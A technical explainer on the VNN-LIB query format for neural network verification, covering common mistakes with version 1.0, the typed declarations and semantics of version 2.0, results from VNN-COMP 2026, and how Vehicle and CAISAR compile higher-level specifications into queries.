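The answer changes at $\epsilon = 0.125$, where both outputs are 1.75 at the corner. The query above counts this tie as a violation. With `>` instead of `>=`, the query would be unsat. The choice should depend on how the deployed program handles ties, but `>=` is more cautious and more portable, since Ma's patterns for simple output comparisons match only `<=` and `>=`.

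With a third class, robustness means that $y_0 > y_1$ *and* $y_0 > y_2$. The negation turns "and" into "or", because one wrong class is enough for a violation:

```
(assert (or (>= Y_1 Y_0) (>= Y_2 Y_0)))
```

A classifier with ten classes needs nine alternatives.

### Mistakes that still produce an answer

A verifier can reject a file with a missing bracket, but if a well-formed file describes the wrong problem, the verifier returns an answer for that problem and the user has to notice the mistake.

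The most common mistake is to assert the property instead of its violation. If the last line of the example is `(assert (>= Y_0 Y_1))`, the verifier searches for an input that the network classifies *correctly*. It will return sat, perhaps with (1.0, 0.5) itself as the "counterexample", so the usual symptom is a quick sat with a correctly classified input. The mistake is worse if the network is wrong on every input in the region, because the verifier would then return unsat, which looks like a proof that the property holds.

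Experts have made this mistake in published work. Ma introduces VNN-LIB with a file that asserts `(>= Y_0 Y_1)` and explains the assertion as a requirement that must hold for all inputs. Demarchi and colleagues give an example from adaptive cruise control, where a network has to suggest an acceleration between −3 and 1. They write this safe range as the output condition and expect the verifier to return true if the outputs satisfy it. A verifier that follows the competition's rules would search for an input that produces an acceleration within the safe range, so the competition's version of the query has to describe an acceleration below −3 or above 1.

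A half-correct negation is harder to spot. Suppose the third class of the small network always scores 0, and someone writes the two alternatives as separate assertions. The verifier then looks for an input where both wrong classes score at least as high as class 0. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, class 0 never scores below 1.1, so the verifier returns unsat, even though (0.8, 0.7) violates the property.

The wrong flattening order makes the verifier examine a different input. Swapping the two inputs of the small network moves the centre of the region to (0.5, 1.0), where the outputs are 1.5 and 2.0, so the centre itself satisfies the query. With images, the usual cause is a framework that stores the colour channel last. The green value of the top-left pixel is then number 1 instead of 1024. The network rarely gives the scrambled image its original class, so the verifier again returns sat quickly.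 The number of variables is the same in either order, so no tool can detect the mistake by counting them.

Wrong units can be more misleading. MathWorks states property 1 of ACAS Xu for an intruder at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at 60 feet per second or less, while the unmanned aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. In *Add ACAS XU property #1 in why3 syntax*, Alberti (2021) writes the same distance condition as a range from 0.6 to 0.6798577687, because the network expects normalised inputs. If the upper end is the maximum distance of 60,760 feet, one normalised unit is 60,261 feet and zero is about 19,791 feet. The two speeds have their own scales.

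Two versions of these networks are in circulation. According to MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, the competition's files need both inputs and outputs shifted and rescaled, while the version in the MathWorks example accepts physical units. MathWorks also multiplies the last layer by −1 so that the highest score wins instead of the lowest. Its property 1 therefore requires the "clear of conflict" score to be at least −1500, where the original limit is at most 1500. Anyone copying this condition into a competition query would have to change both its direction and its scale.

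A mistake in units can produce a reassuring result, as the small network shows. Suppose again that it expects measurements divided by 10, and that the measurements are 10 and 5 with a tolerance of ±2. The correct bounds are 0.8 to 1.2 and 0.3 to 0.7, and with them the query is sat. If the user writes 8 to 12 and 3 to 7 instead, $x_0 - x_1$ is at least 1 and the margin is at least 1.5, so the verifier returns unsat, which is a valid proof about inputs that the network never receives.

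Users can catch most of these errors quickly by evaluating the assertions on the example input and the network's outputs for it. The input should be exactly what the deployed program passes to the network, flattened in the order the network uses. For a correctly classified example, the input assertions should be true and the output condition false. This test doesn't reveal the half-correct negation, because both comparisons are false at the example. If the user knows an input in the region that violates the property, such as (0.8, 0.7), that input should satisfy the whole query.

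### Defects of the format

Some of these mistakes would be easier to avoid if VNN-LIB 1.0 had a precise definition. Cordeiro and colleagues criticise the format on largely the same grounds as Roy and colleagues, who designed version 2.0.

Version 1.0 has no formal grammar, and Roy and colleagues write that solvers have implemented mutually incompatible variants of it as a result. Stanley Bak, one of the organisers of VNN-COMP, wrote an example parser for the competition. David Shriver later wrote another, *vnnlib*, whose README describes the language it accepts as a superset of what Bak's parser supported, so a file that works with Shriver's parser can fail with Bak's. VNN-COMP recommended Shriver's parser to entrants in 2025, but many tools have their own, and Ma found their behaviour inconsistent. Ma's converter has a fast path that recognises a disjunction by the opening `(assert (or (and`,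 although Ma's own example of alternative outputs has no `and` inside the `or`.

People who know the format well also disagree about what it contains, which a grammar would settle. Ladner and colleagues say that version 1.0 could not express linear arithmetic constraints. But Ma gives $2Y_0 - 1.5Y_1 \ge 3$ as an example of a valid constraint, and Roy and colleagues say that versions 1.0 and 2.0 have the same arithmetic.

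A query can also refer to only one network, with one input tensor and one output tensor. Checking whether raising $x_0$ in the small network can ever lower $y_0$ requires two inputs, one with a larger $x_0$ than the other, and the output for each, but VNN-LIB 1.0 has names for only one input and one output. For the same reason, a query can't compare a network with its retrained version. It can't set conditions on hidden neurons either. Users have worked around the limit by merging several networks into one ONNX file. Roy and colleagues object that nobody deploys the merged file, and that a verifier can't share bounds between copies of a network unless they are identified as copies.

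The format also gives the user no way to choose a number type. Every variable is `Real`, while the network usually runs in floating point. The 32-bit float nearest to 0.9 is about 0.89999998, just below the lower bound in the example query. Nothing in the file determines whether a counterexample with that value counts. Many verifiers treat the whole network as a function on real numbers, and the user cannot allow or forbid this.

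The most basic complaint about version 1.0 is that it has no semantics, meaning no rule that determines which mathematical problem a file represents. In the cruise-control example, the same output condition is a requirement in the paper that describes the format and a violation in the competition that uses it. The competition's rules define how entrants should interpret the condition, but the language itself does not. Roy and colleagues add that without a semantics, nobody can formally prove the correctness of a verifier that reads VNN-LIB, or of a program that generates or simplifies queries.

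Cordeiro and colleagues also criticise the length of the files. Their robustness example has 792 inputs and 10 classes. At one line per declaration and bound, it needs 2,386 lines before the output condition, for a property that takes one line of mathematics. A query also cannot refer to a dataset, so checking robustness around a thousand images means writing out the pixel bounds for each one. These objections are weaker than the others, because a short script can generate the files but cannot make an ambiguous file unambiguous.

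### Why it was adopted anyway

VNN-LIB 1.0 was easy to implement because it was narrow. Verifiers mostly need a box of inputs and some linear constraints on the outputs, and a typical file translates directly into these. Ma's converter stores each output comparison as a row in the form $b + Ay \ge 0$. For the small network, $y_1 \ge y_0$ becomes $b = 0$ and $A = (-1, 1)$. Simple text patterns were enough for 972 of the 1,000 competition queries, and the other 28 needed a full parser. A research group could therefore support the format without first adopting an SMT library.

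Ma complains that text files load slowly, taking an average of 152 milliseconds per query compared with 1.4 for a binary file. The delay adds up over thousands of runs, but it is small compared with the 116 seconds that the competition allows for an ACAS Xu instance. It may also come more from the parsers than from the format. Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, reports that the new version's parsers are between 2 and 1,000 times faster than those in some existing solvers.

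Users who don't want to write the notation can use CoCoNet, the graphical tool that Demarchi and colleagues published with the format. It has a form for entering bounds and saves the network and property as separate files. Roy and colleagues criticise version 1.0 but describe it as widely adopted. In the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the regular track had a version 2.0 query, but according to Ladner and colleagues, tools still fell back on the 1.0 file whenever the query used a construct they didn't support.

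## What VNN-LIB 2.0 adds

Daggitt announced VNN-LIB 2.0 in December 2025, and Roy and colleagues published the theory behind it in May 2026. Version 1.0 queries use names such as `X_0`, whose meaning is set by convention. In version 2.0, a query first declares its networks, with the type and shape of every input and output, and its assertions can refer only to what it has declared. Most of the other additions build on these declarations.

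### The parts of a query

A file starts with a line that states the version of VNN-LIB, so that a program can report an incompatible version instead of misreading the query. One or more network declarations follow, and the assertions come last. After the version line, the robustness query for the small network with $\epsilon = 0.1$ looks like this:

```
(declare-network net
  (declare-input X real [1,2])
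  (declare-output Y real [1,2]))

(assert (and (>= X[0,0] 0.9) (<= X[0,0] 1.1)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,1] 0.4) (<= X[0,1] 0.6)))
(assert (>= Y[0,1] Y[0,0]))
```

Each tensor has a name, an element type and a shape. `X[0,1]` is the value in row 0 and column 1. Indices start at zero, and every dimension needs an index.

The indices remove the need to flatten tensors by hand. In an image of shape [1, 3, 32, 32], the green value of the top-left pixel is `X[0,1,0,0]` instead of `X_1024`. If the network stores the colour channel last, its input has the shape [1, 32, 32, 3], which doesn't match the declaration, so the typing rules reject the combination before any search begins. In version 1.0 the same mistake produced a quick and misleading `sat`. The check can't detect swapped inputs in the small network, or swapped rows and columns in a square image, because neither swap changes the shape.

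Declaring whole tensors also shortens the files. Cordeiro and colleagues complained about a robustness query with 792 inputs and 10 classes, which needed 802 lines of declarations in version 1.0 and now needs one network declaration. The 1,584 input bounds remain, because an assertion can compare only single numbers, not whole tensors.

A declaration describes an interface and doesn't name an ONNX file. The user pairs each declared network name with a file when calling the verifier. The verifier matches inputs and outputs by their order, so their names in the query need not match those in the file. Roy and colleagues chose this so that users don't have to rewrite their queries whenever they export a network again and the exporter picks new names. But if a new export swaps two inputs of the same type and shape, the query will still pass every check and describe the wrong problem.

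Assertions can use `and`, `or`, six comparisons (`<`, `<=`, `>`, `>=`, `==` and `!=`), and addition, subtraction and multiplication. The grammar has no `not`, but each comparison has an opposite in the list, so an author can remove any negation by moving it inwards. Both sides of a comparison must have the same element type. The type comes from the variables, so an assertion without any, such as `(<= 0.0 1.0)`, is invalid. The rules also forbid harmless mixing of types, such as adding a 16-bit float to a 32-bit one.

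None of this catches the most common mistake from version 1.0, which is asserting the property instead of its violation, because the resulting query is still well-formed.

### Several inputs, hidden values and several networks

A network may have any number of inputs and outputs. Roy and colleagues give the example of a network that takes an image and ten metadata values, and returns a bounding box and 1,000 class scores. Each of the four tensors has its own declaration, and the bounding box can have an integer type while the others use floats.

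`declare-hidden` names a value inside the network. In the small network, the second node produces a tensor named H, containing the two hidden neurons. Adding the line `(declare-hidden H real [1,2] "H")` between the input and output declarations lets assertions refer to them. The robustness query could then end with `(assert (<= H[0,1] 0.0))` to check whether the second neuron can become inactive anywhere in the region. It can't, because $x_0 - x_1$ is at least 0.3 there, so the query is unsat.

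The string in quotation marks is the tensor's name in the ONNX file, so the names of hidden values do have to match. This makes such queries fragile. If an exporter merges the third and fourth nodes of the small network into a single `Gemm`, the tensor S between them no longer exists, and a query about S becomes invalid even though the network still computes the same function.

A query can also declare several networks, and two markers describe how they are related. `equal-to` means that two declarations refer to the same model file. It isn't enough that two files compute the same function. `isomorphic-to` means that the two models have the same graph but may have different weights, as when someone retrains a network and wants to know how far its outputs have moved. If `Y` and `V` are the first outputs of the old and new networks, the assertion

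```
(assert (or (> (- Y[0,0] V[0,0]) 0.1)
            (> (- V[0,0] Y[0,0]) 0.1)))
```

asks for an input where they differ by more than 0.1, provided that other assertions make the inputs equal. A marked declaration must point to an unmarked one, so a third copy of a network refers to the first copy and not to the second. This rules out circular references without making any query impossible.

Roy and colleagues mention quantised networks, which store numbers at lower precision, as another use for `isomorphic-to`. The typing rules complicate this because, although the marker allows the two networks to have different element types, an assertion can't compare a 32-bit output with a 16-bit one. Declaring every tensor as `real` avoids the problem but permits the verifier to ignore rounding in the activations, which is part of what quantisation changes.

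A specification can also chain networks. If one network generates an image and another classifies it, assertions can require each pixel of the first network's output to equal the corresponding input of the second. For a 32-by-32 colour image, this takes 3,072 equalities. The alternative is to join the networks in one ONNX file. According to Ladner and colleagues, the proposers of the competition's cGAN benchmark do this with an image generator and the network that evaluates its images.

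### A monotonicity query

Version 2.0 lets a user declare the small network twice to ask whether raising $x_0$ can ever lower $y_0$, which version 1.0 couldn't express directly. In this example, both inputs lie between −1 and 1.

```
(declare-network low
  (declare-input XL real [1,2])
  (declare-output YL real [1,2]))

(declare-network high
  (equal-to low)
  (declare-input XH real [1,2])
  (declare-output YH real [1,2]))

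(assert (<= -1.0 XL[0,0]))
(assert (<= XL[0,0] XH[0,0]))
(assert (<= XH[0,0] 1.0))

(assert (and (<= -1.0 XL[0,1]) (<= XL[0,1] 1.0)))
(assert (== XH[0,1] XL[0,1]))

(assert (< YH[0,0] YL[0,0]))
```

The first three assertions keep both values of $x_0$ in range and make the one in `high` at least as large as the other. The next two bound $x_1$ and make it the same in both copies. The last one is the violation, where the larger $x_0$ gives a smaller $y_0$.

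The query is unsat. The first output is

$$y_0 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_0 + x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1).$$

Raising $x_0$ raises both sums, and a ReLU never decreases when its input grows, so $y_0$ can't fall. The second output can fall, so the query is sat if the last assertion compares `YH[0,1]` with `YL[0,1]` instead. With $x_1 = -1$, for example, raising $x_0$ from 0 to 0.5 lowers $y_1$ from −0.5 to −1. A sat answer must supply a tensor for every declared input, so the counterexample consists of two inputs, (0, −1) and (0.5, −1).

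The inequality in the last line must be strict because, with `<=`, any input paired with itself would satisfy the query, and every network would appear to violate monotonicity. Some tools don't accept strict inequalities. One was Agate, an early-stage verifier that David Shriver entered in the 2026 competition with its own parser. For such a tool, the query can instead require a minimum drop, as in `(<= (+ YH[0,0] 0.001) YL[0,0])`. An unsat answer then proves only that $y_0$ never falls by 0.001 or more.

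The `equal-to` marker helps the verifier with the search. If the verifier bounds each copy separately, it finds that both sums lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 2 and each copy of $y_0$ between 0 and 4. The difference between the copies could then be anything from −4 to 4, which is inconclusive. Because the marker identifies the networks as copies, the verifier can instead pair each neuron with its counterpart. If $x_0$ is larger by $d$ in `high`, each sum is also larger by $d$, and each ReLU is larger by between 0 and $d$. The difference in $y_0$ therefore lies between 0 and $2d$, so it can't be negative, and the verifier has its proof without splitting the problem.

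Even a verifier that doesn't pair neurons can save work by computing the bounds once and using them for both copies where the input ranges are the same. Roy and colleagues expect this kind of sharing to improve efficiency "drastically", but they report no timings.

### What the query means

ONNX's definitions are informal and change over time, so Roy and colleagues list the information VNN-LIB requires about a model format. They call this list a *network theory* and write it as $\Psi$. VNN-LIB works with any format that supplies this information, and the standard never refers to a particular ONNX operator.

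The list has three parts. The first covers notation: which element types exist, how the format represents tensors and models, how to refer to a value inside a model, and which values are its final outputs. The second covers types. The theory must determine, for example, whether 0.5 is a valid `int32`, what shapes a given model accepts and produces, and when two models are isomorphic. The third covers meaning. The theory must supply the set of numbers each element type represents and the function that computes each value in a model from the inputs. It must also define comparison and arithmetic, because adding two 32-bit floats differs from adding two real numbers.

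In practice, each ONNX opset has its own network theory. If a future opset introduces a new number format, only the theory has to change, and VNN-LIB can remain at version 2.0. The verifier reads the opset from the model file, not from the query, and should stop with an error if a query involves files with different opsets. This could be a nuisance for anyone comparing an old network with its retrained successor, since the two exports may well use different opsets. Roy and colleagues say discussions on loosening the rule are under way.

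With a network theory in place, a query has an exact meaning. Let $N$ be its network declarations, $A$ its assertions, and $M$ the model files that the user supplies. Let $T$ assign a tensor to every declared input. From these, the verifier can compute a table $\Delta(N, M, T)$ with the value of every declared variable. It takes the inputs from $T$ and gets the hidden values and outputs by applying the models. The query then asks whether

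$$\exists T:\; \bigwedge_{a \in A} [\![ a ]\!]^{\Delta(N, M, T)},$$

where $[\![ a ]\!]$ is the truth value of assertion $a$ when its variables have the values in the table. In words, is there a choice of inputs that makes all the assertions true at once? For the monotonicity query, with $f$ for the network, $u$ for the input of `low` and $v$ for the input of `high`, the formula becomes

$$\exists u, v \in \mathbb{R}^2:\; -1 \le u_0 \le v_0 \le 1 \;\wedge\; -1 \le u_1 \le 1 \;\wedge\; v_1 = u_1 \;\wedge\; f(v)_0 < f(u)_0.$$

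The VNN-LIB language itself now defines every query as a search for inputs that satisfy the assertions, which settles that the output condition describes a violation of the requirement rather than the requirement itself.

The definition still depends on $\Psi$. Roy and colleagues make clear what ONNX has to supply, but they can't supply it themselves, so two verifiers can still interpret the query the same way and the network differently. The theory does make it possible to prove things about programs that transform queries. For example, someone could prove that a simplification preserves the answer for every possible $\Psi$, without knowing anything about ONNX.

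### Permission to use real numbers

If a query declares its tensors as `float32`, an unsat answer must hold for the network as it runs in 32-bit arithmetic. Verifiers that reason over real numbers can't guarantee this. Roy and colleagues thought that declaring these verifiers non-compliant would be as undesirable as ignoring the problem, so they added the type `real`. A user who declares tensors as `real` allows the verifier to reason over real numbers and accepts that the answer may be wrong for the deployed network.

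A query must use `real` for all its tensors or for none. The network theory makes `real` easy to define. Roy and colleagues build a second theory, $\Psi_{\mathbb{R}}$, from $\Psi$. It has `real` as its only element type and interprets each model as a function on real numbers. The models stay the same, and the element types recorded in the ONNX file no longer matter as long as the shapes match. All the rules for syntax, types and meaning carry over unchanged.

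The choice of type can slightly change the problem even for the inputs. The 32-bit float nearest to 0.9 is just below 0.9, so it lies outside the region in a `real` query with the bound `(>= X[0,0] 0.9)`. In a `float32` query, the constant 0.9 presumably stands for that float, which then lies on the boundary and is included.

Users who want answers from most current tools will probably write `real` for some time. The label records an assumption that used to be unstated, though it doesn't make the answer any safer. It also leaves `float32` free for tools that are sound for floating-point arithmetic. PyRAT's developers, for example, claim this when the tool runs on a CPU.

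### Reporting what a verifier supports

Few verifiers can handle everything the new grammar allows, so the standard defines *logics*, an idea from SMT-LIB. Each logic identifies a part of the language that a class of verifiers may support. A verifier can, for instance, reject queries with several networks, hidden values or products of variables and still conform to the standard. This lets developers move to version 2.0 first and add features later.

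The standard also specifies a command-line interface. One part of it is a common way to start a verifier on a query and its model files. Another is a command, `supports`, with which the verifier reports its capabilities. The *VNN-LIB Solver Database*, an online collection maintained under the VNNLIB name, gathers these reports. For each release that a developer registers, it installs the verifier once, runs the command, records the output and deletes the installation. Users can then search the records with a small Python package. The command

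```
vnnfilter --arithmetic POLY --operators Conv
```

finds verifiers that report support for convolutions and for a class of arithmetic named `POLY`, presumably polynomials. Shriver and colleagues had to compile this kind of information by hand for their survey. The records have the weakness of any self-description, since a verifier can accept `Conv` and still time out on every convolutional network of interesting size. They also cover only verifiers that implement the new interface.

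The VNN-LIB team released a C++ library that parses queries and checks their types, with versions for Python and Julia, so that developers don't have to write their own parsers. Daggitt says upgrading a tool takes three steps: add the library, change the code that goes through the property, and support the new command line. He calls this "relatively painless" and planned to send a team of students to help in early 2026. The second step is likely to be the hardest, because a tool built for one box of inputs and a few rows of output constraints has no data structure for an assertion that relates the inputs of two networks. An official library also doesn't guarantee that everyone will use it. Agate, for example, has a separate parser and doesn't support strict inequalities.

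Roy and colleagues also wrote the entire standard in Agda, a proof assistant that accepts a definition only if its types are consistent. This rules out some ambiguities that a reader of the English text could miss, and developers can use the Agda version to prove that their own tools follow the standard. It doesn't show that any existing verifier, or the C++ parser, does so. An example in the published paper names a network `f-copy`, which a parser would have rejected because the paper's grammar doesn't allow hyphens in names.

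### Use in the 2026 competition

All 24 benchmarks in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 came with queries in both version 1.0 and version 2.0. Ladner and colleagues take the version 2.0 queries as a sign that the community wants to verify more complex properties, but version 1.0 could already express every one of these problems. The version 2.0 queries tested only whether tools could read the new syntax, and support for it was optional. SobolBox, for example, accepts only version 1.0.

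The extended track is the better test because four of its six benchmarks existed only in version 2.0. Each of the four has 50 instances with an average time limit of about 100 seconds, and together they make up 200 of the competition's 3,618 instances. Ladner and colleagues were still waiting for descriptions from the proposers, but the names indicate which new features each benchmark uses.

| Benchmark | Networks | Likely new feature |
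|---|---|---|
| Monotonic ACAS Xu | 31 | Two equal copies of a network |
| Isomorphic ACAS Xu | 50 | Two networks with different weights |
| Nonlinear adaptive cruise control | 1 | Products of variables |
| Smart Turn multimodal | 1 | Several inputs |

A benchmark entered the regular track if at least half of the participants voted for it. None of these four received enough votes, so most teams preferred not to be ranked on them in that track.

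Six of the thirteen tools appear in the extended ranking. In each benchmark, the tool with the most points scores 100 and the others receive a proportion of that, so the maximum over six benchmarks is 600. The two older benchmarks can contribute at most 200, so anything above that must come from the four new ones.

| Tool | Extended score | Minimum from the four new benchmarks (of 400) |
|---|---|---|
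| α,β-CROWN | 600.0 | 400.0 |
| Vibecheck | 574.0 | 374.0 |
| PyRAT | 478.0 | 278.0 |
| NNV | 271.3 | 71.3 |
| n2v | 178.0 | 0 |
| CORA | 158.0 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN therefore had the top score, alone or tied, on all four. Vibecheck, a verifier from Stony Brook University, can't have been far behind on any of them. CORA's minimum is misleadingly low. Its developers list monotonic and isomorphic ACAS Xu as their only extended benchmarks, in which case all 158 points came from these two, out of a possible 200. n2v, a Python successor to NNV, may have earned its points entirely on the older problems. These scores are relative to the best tool, so they don't determine how many of the 50 instances in a benchmark even the winner solved.

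PyRAT's developers say they extended it to queries with several inputs and networks, and that its relational zonotopes helped. A relational zonotope records how values depend on each other as well as their ranges, and the monotonicity query needs this information. NeuralSAT finished fourth in the regular track but didn't enter the extended one. So three or four tools could make good use of the new features within months of the release, while most tools read the new files only as a different notation for old problems. The organisers want to drop version 1.0 in 2027 and use the standard command line, which would at least remove the fallback.

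### What a query still cannot express

Version 2.0 allows products of variables, so a query can contain any polynomial condition. It can express conditions involving absolute values by splitting them into two comparisons, and conditions involving maximums by splitting them into several. It can also express a limit on how fast the output changes by using two copies of the network and, for Euclidean distances, comparing squares.

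Division is sometimes avoidable, because $y_0 / y_1 \le 2$ is equivalent to $y_0 \le 2y_1$ if $y_1$ is positive. Sines, exponentials and square roots of arbitrary expressions are harder to handle. A square root can be replaced by an extra unknown only if some network declares an input for it, since a query has no free variables of its own. Sines still require the workaround used under version 1.0 for ml4acopf, a benchmark on electrical power grids. Its property depends on sines and cosines of the network's outputs, so the network was given extra nodes that compute the violation, and the query only has to check the result. As with merged networks, the verified file then differs from the deployed one.

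A query also can't mention derivatives. It can use two copies of a network to express that $y_0$ never falls as $x_0$ rises, but it can't directly express that the slope of $y_0$ is at most 3 at a given point. Roy and colleagues have received one proposal to add derivatives and another to add a standard format for proof certificates.

The formula for the meaning of a query has a single "there exists" at the front, so a query cannot express properties that alternate between "for all" and "there exists". One such property is that for every $x_0$, some $x_1$ puts the input of the small network in class 1. This is true because setting $x_1 = x_0$ gives class 1 a lead of 0.5. A violation would be an $x_0$ for which *every* $x_1$ gives class 0, and VNN-LIB has no way to write "every" inside a query. The claim "from every state, the controller has a safe action available" has the same form. A query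 also cannot describe a system that runs for an unlimited number of steps, because it must declare each use of the network separately.

The language still has no loops, named constants or references to a dataset, so queries about many images remain as repetitive as before.

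## Generating queries from higher-level specification languages

Even people who can read VNN-LIB have good reasons not to write it by hand. Robustness queries are long and repetitive, and queries about a controller contain converted numbers that are hard to recognise. One property can also require several queries. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) turns the ten ACAS Xu properties into 42 queries. Users can instead state the requirement once, in a language with functions and quantifiers, and let a compiler generate the queries.

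### The embedding gap

Engineers state requirements in metres and seconds, while a network computes on normalised vectors. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, analyse what this does to a proof about a whole system. Let $s$ be the ordinary program around the network $f$. An embedding $e$ converts physical quantities into the network's inputs, and an unembedding $u$ converts its outputs back, so the program actually calls $u \circ f \circ e$. A proof about the system then has three parts:

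$$\forall h:\ \Phi(h) \Rightarrow \Psi(s(h)), \qquad \forall g:\ \Xi(g) \Rightarrow \Phi(u \circ g \circ e), \qquad \Xi(f).$$

Here $\Psi$ is the requirement on the whole system, $\Phi$ is the requirement on the component in physical units, and $\Xi$ is the requirement on the bare network. A proof assistant such as Agda is suited to proving that $\Phi$ implies $\Psi$, and a neural network verifier can check $\Xi(f)$. Neither is suited to linking $\Xi$ to $\Phi$. Verifiers can't reason about arbitrary code in $e$ and $u$, and in a proof assistant the user would have to write out $\Xi$ by hand, possibly over tens of thousands of inputs. Daggitt and colleagues call the lack of a practical way to make this link the *embedding gap*.

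Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a cross-wind. The wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. A network receives the current reading $c$ and the previous reading $p$, and outputs a change in velocity $v$. The requirement $\Psi$ is that the car never leaves the road, and $\Phi$ is

$$|c| \le 3.25 \;\wedge\; |p| \le 3.25 \;\Rightarrow\; |v + 2c - p| < 1.25.$$

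The limit of 1.25 comes from the model of the car. If the car is now at $q$ and was at $q'$ one step earlier, its next position is $2q - q' + v$ plus the change in wind speed. Sensor errors can alter $2q - q'$ by at most 0.75, and the change in wind speed adds at most 1. The next position is therefore less than $1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3$ metres from the centre, so the car stays on the road. Daggitt and colleagues prove this in Agda by induction over the time steps.

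### One requirement through Vehicle

Vehicle is the language and compiler that they built to close the gap. In a slightly shortened form, the car's requirement looks like this:

```
@network
controller : Tensor Real [2] -> Tensor Real [1]

scale : Tensor Real [2] -> Tensor Real [2]
scale r = [ (r ! 0 + 4.0) / 8.0 , (r ! 1 + 4.0) / 8.0 ]

inRange : Tensor Real [2] -> Bool
inRange r = -3.25 <= r ! 0 <= 3.25 and -3.25 <= r ! 1 <= 3.25

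@property
staysOnRoad : Bool
staysOnRoad = forall r . inRange r =>
  -1.25 < controller (scale r) ! 0 + 2 * r ! 0 - r ! 1 < 1.25
```

The operator `!` selects an element, so `r ! 0` is the current reading and `r ! 1` the previous one, both in metres. The function `scale` is the embedding $e$, which maps values from [−4, 4] onto [0, 1]. The output needs no conversion. The specification gives only the network's type, and the user supplies the ONNX file when running the compiler. Types include tensor sizes, so the compiler rejects a specification that passes three readings to the controller.

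The compiler first turns "for all" into a search for a violation. The conclusion requires $-1.25 < v + 2c - p < 1.25$, so a violation is a value of at most −1.25 or at least 1.25.

Next, the compiler replaces the call to the network with new variables, $x_0$ and $x_1$ for its inputs and $y_0$ for its output. It records the equations $x_0 = (c + 4)/8$ and $x_1 = (p + 4)/8$ and solves them for the readings, which gives $c = 8x_0 - 4$ and $p = 8x_1 - 4$. Substituting these removes $c$ and $p$ from the problem. The range from −3.25 to 3.25 becomes 0.09375 to 0.90625, and the controlled quantity becomes

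$$v + 2c - p = 16x_0 - 8x_1 + y_0 - 4.$$

The result is two queries with the same input bounds. One looks for $16x_0 - 8x_1 + y_0 \le 2.75$ and the other for $16x_0 - 8x_1 + y_0 \ge 5.25$. Daggitt and colleagues print both in the format of the verifier Marabou. In VNN-LIB 2.0, the "too low" query would look like this after the version line:

```
(declare-network controller
  (declare-input X real [2])
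  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.09375) (<= X[0] 0.90625)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.09375) (<= X[1] 0.90625)))
(assert (<= (+ (* 16.0 X[0]) (* -8.0 X[1]) Y[0]) 2.75))
```

A reviewer who knows the car but not the scaling could hardly tell whether 2.75 is right.

Along with the queries, the compiler stores a plan for combining the answers. The car's property holds if both queries are unsat and fails if either is sat. If one is unsat and the other times out, the property remains undecided. The compiler turns a larger specification into a tree of "and" and "or" nodes with groups of queries at the leaves. A "there exists" statement holds as soon as one query in its group is sat, while a "for all" statement requires every query in its group to be unsat.

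Vehicle uses the same equations to translate a counterexample back into sensor readings. Suppose a badly trained controller always outputs 0. The verifier might answer the "too high" query with $x_0 = 0.90625$ and $x_1 = 0.5$. Vehicle converts these values to a current reading of 3.25 metres and a previous reading of 0. An engineer can see at once that the car appears to have drifted from the centre to the edge in one step and that the controller does nothing.

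Verification can take hours or days, so Vehicle can save the results with hashes of the network and dataset files. A later check compares the hashes without running the verifier again. Vehicle's export to Agda relies on this check, and the Agda proof fails if someone retrains the network and replaces the file. Vehicle can also compile the specification into a loss function, which penalises violations during training but doesn't guarantee that the trained network satisfies the property.

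### Removing variables that a query cannot declare

The car's equations are easy to solve because each contains one unknown. Other specifications need more work, because a VNN-LIB query can contain only the network's own variables. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey give the example of a network with inputs $x_0 = a_0 + a_1$ and $x_1 = a_0 - a_1$, where both $a_0$ and $a_1$ must be positive. A compiler that targets SMT-LIB can declare $a_0$ and $a_1$ as extra variables, but one that targets VNN-LIB has to solve for them and write the conditions as $0.5(x_0 + x_1) > 0$ and $0.5(x_0 - x_1) > 0$.

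Sometimes the equations don't determine the original variables. If a network receives only the sum $x = a + b$, with $a$ and $b$ both between 0 and 1, then substituting $a = x - b$ leaves $b$ unknown. Vehicle then uses Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which eliminates a variable by requiring each of its lower bounds to be at most each of its upper bounds. Here the lower bounds on $b$ are 0 and $x - 1$, and the upper bounds are 1 and $x$, so the result is $0 \le x \le 2$. To translate a counterexample such as $x = 1.5$ back to the original variables, Vehicle has to choose a value of $b$ between 0.5 and 1 and then compute $a$.

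The number of inputs can make this slow. Solving a system of linear equations can take time proportional to the cube of the number of variables, and even a small 28-by-28 image has 784. Vehicle therefore tries to solve for a whole tensor at once and considers individual elements only if that fails. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey found that compilation times for robustness and monotonicity specifications with 100 to 6,000 inputs grew linearly. Without this shortcut, robustness specifications became impractical to compile even for fairly small networks. A release note reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of vehicle-lang* reports that an earlier improvement cut the time for handwritten digits from about 50 years per image to 1.5 seconds.

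The compiler also looks for calls to the same network with equal inputs. A specification that contains both `f a > 0` and `f a < 1` would otherwise produce two copies of the network, and each extra copy can increase the verifier's running time exponentially.

### CAISAR's specifications and verifiers

CAISAR, from CEA-List, puts the conversion into the network instead of the query. Its specifications use WhyML, the language of Why3, an established platform for proving ordinary programs correct. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) describes additions to WhyML for vectors, datasets and models. A specification loads an ONNX file with `read_model` and applies the model with `@@`, so `nn2 @@ (nn1 @@ x)` passes the output of one network to another.

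CAISAR first evaluates what it can. For example, it reads the dataset and expands a statement about every element of a vector into one statement per element if the length is known. It then turns arithmetic that the query format can't express into extra ONNX nodes and generates a new network file. For the car, the new network could take both readings in metres, scale them, run the controller and output $v + 2c - p$. The query would keep the original limits of 3.25 and 1.25. CAISAR doesn't have to invert the arithmetic, so a specification can add two variables before passing them to the network. But the verifier receives a network that differs from the deployed one, and it has to support the added nodes.

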